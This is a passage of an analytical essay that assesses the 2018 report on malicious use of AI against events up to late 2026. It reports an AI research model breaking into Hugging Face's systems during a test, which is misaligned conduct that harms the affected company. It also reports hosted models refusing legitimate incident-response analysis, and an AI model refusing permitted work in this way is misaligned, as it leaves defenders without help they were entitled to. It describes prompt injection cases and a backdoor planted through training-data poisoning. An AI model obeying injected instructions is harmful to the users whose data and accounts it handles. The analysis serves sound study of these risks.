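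A fake can do harm without changing any votes if it leads people to distrust real recordings. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts feared this. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change people's opinions of a candidate.

The experimental evidence on video is more encouraging. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians could escape a real scandal by calling it misinformation. The excuse won back some support when the evidence was a written report but not when it was a video, so "seeing is believing" still held. However, the experiments ended in 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available, so they can't show how much authority video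 has now.

Voters have poor tools for checking whether a clip is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

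### Sexual deepfakes

Brundage and colleagues gave sexual deepfakes one paragraph. They described how face-swapped adult videos, clearly labelled as fictitious, had spread on Reddit in late 2017, and they took the realism of some as an early sign that people would stop trusting recordings. This misidentified the harm, because a video can humiliate the woman whose face appears in it even if it is labelled as fake and nobody believes it.

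The damage since then has been large. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to Raza. Better detection may explain part of that roughly 260-fold rise, but hardly all of it. In South Korea in August 2024, a deepfake scandal involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and over 80% of the suspects the authorities identified were minors. Mainstream products contributed too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026.

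Forging nude photographs with AI is mainly an expanded threat, because a skilled retoucher could already do it. It is also the clearest case of AI creating new attackers, since schoolchildren have used it to make fake nudes of their classmates that would once have taken an expert. There is little evidence that AI has created new attackers in hacking.

The threat fits badly into the report's categories of digital, physical and political security, which may be one reason the 2018 report left it out. Research on deepfake detection had a similar gap. Of 389 detection papers that Raza assigned to a specific threat, 71% dealt with videos of public figures and only one dealt with intimate images made by the victim's peers.

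### Drones and autonomous weapons

Most robots in 2018 had human pilots, and Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make them more dangerous by making them autonomous. Wars since then have shown how much damage drones can do with human pilots. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia and hit dozens of aircraft, by its own count. President Zelensky said an equal number of operators took part, although Ukrainian officials said software could take over if a drone lost its signal.

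This was a coordinated mass attack launched from close by and directed from far away, much like the 2018 scenarios except that it needed 117 pilots. Whether autonomy would make such an attack new depends on the attacker. A state that can train 117 pilots would only save on wages, but a lone terrorist who can't recruit 117 accomplices could carry out an attack that was previously impossible for them. That is why the scenario of one person launching many armed drones was worth including. A swarm of thousands of drones that coordinates at machine speed would be new for any attacker.

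Drones in the war in Ukraine have become more autonomous largely because of jamming, one of the conditions in which Brundage and colleagues thought human control might be infeasible. By 2025, both armies had drones that a pilot flies towards a target and that software guides over the last stretch if the radio link fails. The pilot still picks the target. Both armies also have drones that need no AI to resist jamming, because the pilot controls them through a trailing fibre-optic cable that radio jammers can't block.

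Real swarms have been small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software that let drones, typically three at a time, divide up an attack among themselves, with a person authorising the strike. A United Nations panel's 2021 report on Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, and said that such weapons had hunted retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone while operating without that link.

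All of this is warfare between organised forces, and a country that uses drones against an invader is a doubtful example of "malicious use". The cleaning-robot story is closer to assassination or terrorism. Its nearest match is the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. According to a New York Times investigation, Israeli agents used a machine gun mounted on a parked truck, which a sniper in another country fired by satellite link while AI corrected for the signal delay and the recoil. Because a person identified the victim and fired, the weapon is more like the self-aiming rifles listed in the 2018 report than the robot. The killing was also carried out by a state rather than a terrorist group.

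The best-documented drone attacks by non-state groups up to 2025 used either pilots or preset routes, so AI had little to do with them. In August 2018, attackers piloted two drones carrying explosives towards Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used piloted drones to drop explosives on Israeli observation posts.

### Attacks on AI systems

#### Adversarial examples

A machine-learning system processes an image as many thousands of numbers. Tiny changes to those numbers can add up to a wrong answer if they all push the system's answer in the same direction, even if a person notices nothing. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of an image of a stop sign with a few pixels changed.

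An attacker cannot alter a physical road sign pixel by pixel, however, and a car's camera views the sign from many angles. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attack could still work under those conditions. They put stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier misread it as a speed-limit sign in 85% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. The classifier was the researchers' own, not one from a commercial vehicle.

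Real attackers have used cruder inputs. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This exploited a weakness that people don't have, since a human driver would have got out and removed the cone, but it took no knowledge of machine learning. Attackers have made more effort when there was money to be gained. In 2021, Chinese prosecutors described how two people had used doctored images to fool a government face-recognition system and had issued fake tax invoices worth about $76 million. Spammers were rewording messages to get past learning-based filters years before 2018. Adversarial inputs are therefore an established form of crime where they make money, but the attack on a car that made them famous remains a research demonstration.

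#### Data poisoning

Poisoning a system's training data can take little material. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a hidden flaw. The number barely changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were trained on far more text. If that holds for even larger models, training on more data will not protect them. The flaw in the experiment was harmless and only made the models produce gibberish.

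Evidence that poisoning works outside the laboratory is disputed. A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda published millions of articles, apparently meant more for AI systems than for human readers, which is good evidence that poisoning has been attempted. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found a rate of only 5%. They concluded that chatbots cited the network mainly on obscure questions for which the chatbots found little else. A chatbot that looks up a bad website may not have learned from it in training, so these tests are poor evidence that the poisoning succeeded.

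#### Model extraction

Brundage and colleagues described an attacker who works out a remote system's parameters by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. Companies that want to copy the abilities of a rival's model don't need its parameters, because they can train their own model on its outputs.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had tried to copy its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with them. The accusation calls for some caution, because Anthropic competes with all three and relied on its own records. Companies have long copied competitors' products, but this method has no close human equivalent, since no expert would answer 16 million questions from strangers.

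#### Prompt injection

The report did not describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Language models receive their operator's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell the two apart. A web page or an email can therefore redirect an AI agent that was only supposed to summarise it. A human clerk would not obey an order to forward the company's files that was buried in an invoice, so this is a weakness of AI systems in the report's sense.

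Attacks on AI systems now occur outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise the work. In a more serious case in February 2026, an attacker published a tampered version of the AI coding tool Cline, and users downloaded that version about 4,000 times. The attacker seems to have obtained the publishing credentials through Cline's AI assistant, which read bug reports from the public.

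Britain's NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers might never eliminate the problem completely. The possible damage also grows with what people allow AI agents to do. A chatbot may give a bad answer, but an agent with access to someone's email and bank account can also leak their messages and transfer their money. Brundage and colleagues correctly expected more attacks on AI systems as their use spread, but they did not list the weakness that has proved most troublesome.

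### The missing biological scenario

None of the 2018 report's scenarios involves using AI to make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues cite biosecurity as a model for AI researchers, because biologists had already debated how openly to publish work that makes organisms more dangerous. The omission is the report's largest gap, given how seriously companies and governments later took the risk. It is understandable, though, because the report looked five years ahead at a time when language models struggled to write a coherent page.

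OpenAI's 2025 framework for severe risks tracks three kinds of AI capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and self-improvement. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by about 30 governments, noted that several developers had added safeguards for this reason.

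"Could not rule out" is a reason for caution, but it does not establish that the models help. In a trial in the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Those with AI were no more likely to complete the core work than those with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is reassuring mainly about the models available at the time.

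The report lists "endowing low-skill individuals with previously high-skill attack capabilities", with self-aiming rifles as the example. AI that helped novices make a pathogen would fit this category. It would be an expanded threat, because a rich enough group could hire a biologist instead. An AI system that designed a pathogen beyond any biologist's ability would be a new threat, and a trial with novices can't measure that danger.

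## The recommendations, the defences and the dispute over openness

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. They wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers on preventing malicious use. They wanted AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously when choosing projects, and to approach the relevant people when they could foresee harm. They urged the field to borrow practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. They also wanted more people in the discussion, including civil society groups, national security experts and the general public.

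Participants at the Oxford workshop had worried that officials who did not understand AI might write bad rules, and that researchers might avoid discussing misuse for fear of damaging the field's reputation and inviting such rules. Their silence would keep officials ill-informed. The report therefore asked both groups to start talking to each other, and asked officials not to hinder research unless the benefits justified it.

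The recommendations are so general that a government could say it had followed the advice after holding one meeting with engineers. The specific measures appear in a research agenda with four areas, mostly as questions to study.

| Research area | Measures to explore | An open question |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from cybersecurity | Red teaming, confidential reporting of flaws, secure chips | Can red teams find most serious flaws, or are there too many ways to attack? |
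| Different models of openness | Risk assessment before publication, central access licensing, selective sharing | Can anyone tell in advance which capabilities are ripe for abuse? |
| A culture of responsibility | Ethics teaching, standards, whistleblower protection | How can standards amount to more than "greenwash"? |
| Technical and policy solutions | Privacy tools, AI for defence, monitoring of computing hardware, new laws | Should developers be liable for malicious use? |

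Brundage and colleagues deliberately framed the agenda as questions because they did not want to propose detailed measures that might prove unworkable. Some of the ideas were unlikely to succeed, such as a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without deleting the original. Another was formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system behaves as intended. Many workshop participants doubted that it would work for complex AI. The questions were a candid way to present such ideas, but they make the agenda hard to score because they don't predict whether a measure will work.

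### The case for sharing less

The proposals on openness caused the most argument. A researcher can publish a rough description of a result, an outline of the program, the full source code, or a trained model with tutorials. Each fuller release reduces the skill and computing power others need to reproduce the capability. Holding back detail therefore shuts out weaker attackers, but it also slows research and obstructs legitimate users.

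Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers in sensitive areas might assess the risks before deciding how much to publish. The report gave voice cloning as its example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. Researchers might share some results only with organisations that had good security and agreed to inspections. Under central access licensing, people would use an AI system as a hosted service without receiving its code. The provider could limit how fast customers used it, which would make mass phishing less economical, and could forbid malicious use in its terms.

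Futurism objected to secrecy, arguing that wrongdoers would get AI anyway, while outside researchers would lose the chance to find biases and security flaws. It added that companies already kept many of their algorithms secret for commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues had already warned that companies should not use fears of misuse as an excuse to protect their competitive position. They also accepted that well-resourced attackers could steal code, or copy a hosted system through model extraction.

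The objection about power is harder to answer. Central access licensing gives a few providers control of a capability, and an insider or a government that controls a provider could misuse it. Some workshop participants considered concentrated power the biggest threat from AI. The report mentions their view but sets most of the problem aside as "systemic" and outside its scope. This weakens its argument, because a measure that reduces the risks it covers could increase one it leaves out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the main benefits of open-weight models.

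*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release a model more openly the safer they have shown it to be. Showing that a model is safe is difficult, however, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that evaluations are better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. If so, few powerful models would ever qualify for the most open tier.

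### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Dafoe also co-wrote the 2018 report. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads.

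This standard usually favours openness about software flaws, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates then deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be hard to fix, as with the locks. A cloned voice exploits people's habit of trusting a voice they know, and no update can remove that habit. Detection also offers limited protection. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter the fake news articles it generated, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the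 other benefits of open science, so this is not a case for secrecy overall.

Hacking tools complicate the comparison with software. Publishing a model that finds flaws leads to a long series of fixes, rather than the single fix that follows from publishing one flaw, and defenders have to install them all. An attacker needs only one organisation that has fallen behind on installing them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that early expert polling leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

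Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. This advice is reasonable for people who might agree on a norm, but a company deciding whether to withhold a model in 2026 can't assume that its foreign rivals will do the same.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists rival releases, theft and model extraction among the ways around a restriction. Commey's model gives each group an average time, *T*, to obtain a substitute for a withheld AI model. If the chance of success stays constant over time, the probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*). In the baseline, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. The table applies these averages to a one-year period and assumes that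 casual criminals have no way around the restriction.

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year if the developer withholds the model | Gain if the developer releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Casual criminals | 0% | 100 percentage points |

Release can therefore be a mistake even if the critics are right that determined attackers will get the technology anyway, because it helps most the attackers who had no other way to get it. The ranking of policies then depends on how much harm casual criminals would do and how much protection defenders would build. Commey assumes the waiting times in the model, and each of its four release policies is best under some set of those assumptions.

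### The GPT-2 experiment

The first prominent test came a year after the report, on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation, spam or phishing. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

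The term comes from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw and wait for a fix before publishing the details. GPT-2 had no comparable fix. Delaying its release could give people time to study the model and prepare, but it could not make them immune to convincing fake text.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while sharing the withheld versions with selected research partners. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw this as a bid for publicity and a threat to academic openness, while people in AI policy were mostly positive. EFF, the digital-rights group where one of the 2018 authors worked, said OpenAI had handled the release badly, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and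 OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) quoted the 2018 report's call for a wider discussion but argued for release, so the recommendation was useful to both sides.

The attempt to restrict access only partly succeeded. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, said he had reproduced the model and would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced a version and published it to show that withholding the model was futile.

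When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but nobody had found them doing so. This doesn't show whether OpenAI's caution worked or was unnecessary. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating. The evidence supports this modest claim about procedure better than any claim that the delay prevented harm.

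GPT-2 is also the best-supported case of the report influencing practice. Amodei, Clark and Brundage helped write both the report and the GPT-2 announcement, and two more of the report's authors, Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts of the announcement. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) had already listed selective sharing as a possible response. But OpenAI justified the decision by quoting its own charter, and the same people might have made the same choice without the report.

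### What companies and governments adopted

By December 2026, many of the measures that the report had listed as questions had some counterpart in law or company practice.

| Idea in the 2018 report | Counterpart by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| Central access licensing | Developers of closed models offer them as hosted services |
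| Sharing with trusted organisations | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, to selected defenders |
| Reporting of flaws | The AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of serious incidents, as New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers, and the AI Act extends the EU's existing protections |
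| Monitoring of computing hardware | The AI Act and SB 53 set thresholds for computing power used in training, and the United States licenses exports of advanced chips |
| Requiring bots to identify themselves | The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system |

The closest match is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, the company held the model back from general release and let selected companies and software maintainers use it to find and fix flaws. The 2018 report had given almost the same example, suggesting that trusted organisations might share AI hacking research to discover vulnerabilities.

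Other matches are looser. Brundage and colleagues asked how a researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system should report it confidentially to the developer. The incident-reporting laws instead require developers to tell governments when something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives them 15 days for most reports, and the RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

SB 53 also applies several of the 2018 report's tools to a much narrower set of dangers. It mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The $25 million deepfake fraud at Arup would fall far below these thresholds, as would nearly all the phishing and impersonation that the report described. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

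The report described a possible public or semi-public database of the world's computing power, similar in spirit to the monitoring of nuclear material. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. This requirement relies on the developer's declaration and doesn't track chips. American export licensing controls chips but, as Commey observes, cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

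Resemblance is poor evidence that the report caused any of this. Hosted access cannot have come from the report, which described it as a model industry was already adopting. Red teaming came from the armed forces and computer security. Belfield says the authors advised several governments and companies. He also lists later developments, such as the GPT-2 decision and a call by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, for impact assessment in peer review. These are evidence that others were taking up similar ideas, but they do not establish where those ideas came from.

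### Can developers hold back dangerous AI?

Brundage and colleagues warned that limiting the spread of code would probably not fully succeed on its own, because some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could resort to espionage. ARTEX, a framework that uses language models to break into computer systems, illustrates the compliance problem. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, after security companies had linked it to state-aligned intrusions, but an English translation appeared there the same day.

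The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX web consoles exposed to the internet between June and late November. Each operator runs a console, and about 90% of those found first appeared after ARTEX was taken down. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300.

These figures overstate the number of attackers. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counted twice, and many consoles belonged to researchers and professional red teams. The removal may not have caused the growth, since publicity about the intrusions could have attracted users anyway. But it failed to stop the spread. Thousands of people could already have had copies by the time the developer removed the code, so ARTEX is better evidence about the effect of recalling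 code than about the effect of never releasing it.

For models that developers never release, what matters is how long others take to match them. Commey cites July 2026 tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, so it may have narrowed less than the institute found.

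Withholding a model with strong hacking ability therefore seems to give defenders about half a year. The delay is shorter for attackers who steal the model or buy access through an illegal reseller, and longer for others, because a model that anyone can download may still be hard to run. Moonshot AI, for example, recommended at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, the open-weight model it released in July 2026.

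Restricted release that gives defenders half a year is useful if they spend it fixing software. It helps much less against voice cloning or fake text, because there is no fix to install. Restricted release therefore makes more sense for models that can hack in 2026 than it did for GPT-2.

### Who can defend themselves

Brundage and colleagues expected governments and major companies to protect themselves first, because they had the most to lose. Small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on protection built into common products or sold cheaply. They also expected it to be much harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking.

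Arrangements in 2026 partly fit this forecast. Claude Mythos Preview went first to large technology companies and maintainers of important software. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026, checks flaws found with AI and passes them to defenders in government and critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws, so it is evidence of who gets priority but not of how well the process works.

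Helping large companies first can protect others too. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, a small firm with no security staff gets the fix through an automatic update. But old servers that nobody updates and passwords that nobody changes still leave the firm vulnerable. Good practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw, so such firms seem mainly to lack maintenance, and better AI alone would not protect them. The five Swiss cases are too few to show whether small companies fared worse than large ones.

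Restrictions on AI can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running in a security test with reduced safeguards, as the main cause. Hugging Face's response team used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial hosted models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house.

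The case supports the argument that defenders need models they control, though a single incident can't show how often hosted models refuse such work. Hugging Face recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model of their own in reserve, which is realistic for a technology company but less so for a dental practice.

The prediction that people would be harder to secure than machines has held up better. In the FBI's figures for 2025, investment fraud, business email compromise and romance fraud, which usually work by deceiving someone, together made up about 60% of all reported cybercrime losses. Most of those losses had no known link to AI, so the figure shows that people were already vulnerable to deception but doesn't measure what AI added. It also leaves out hacking that victims never noticed or reported.

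Companies can defend against some manipulation cheaply, for example by requiring staff to ring a colleague back on a known number before making a large payment. Such a rule would probably have stopped the Arup fraud. But each company has to adopt the rule, and each employee has to follow it even when someone who looks and sounds like the boss says the payment is urgent.
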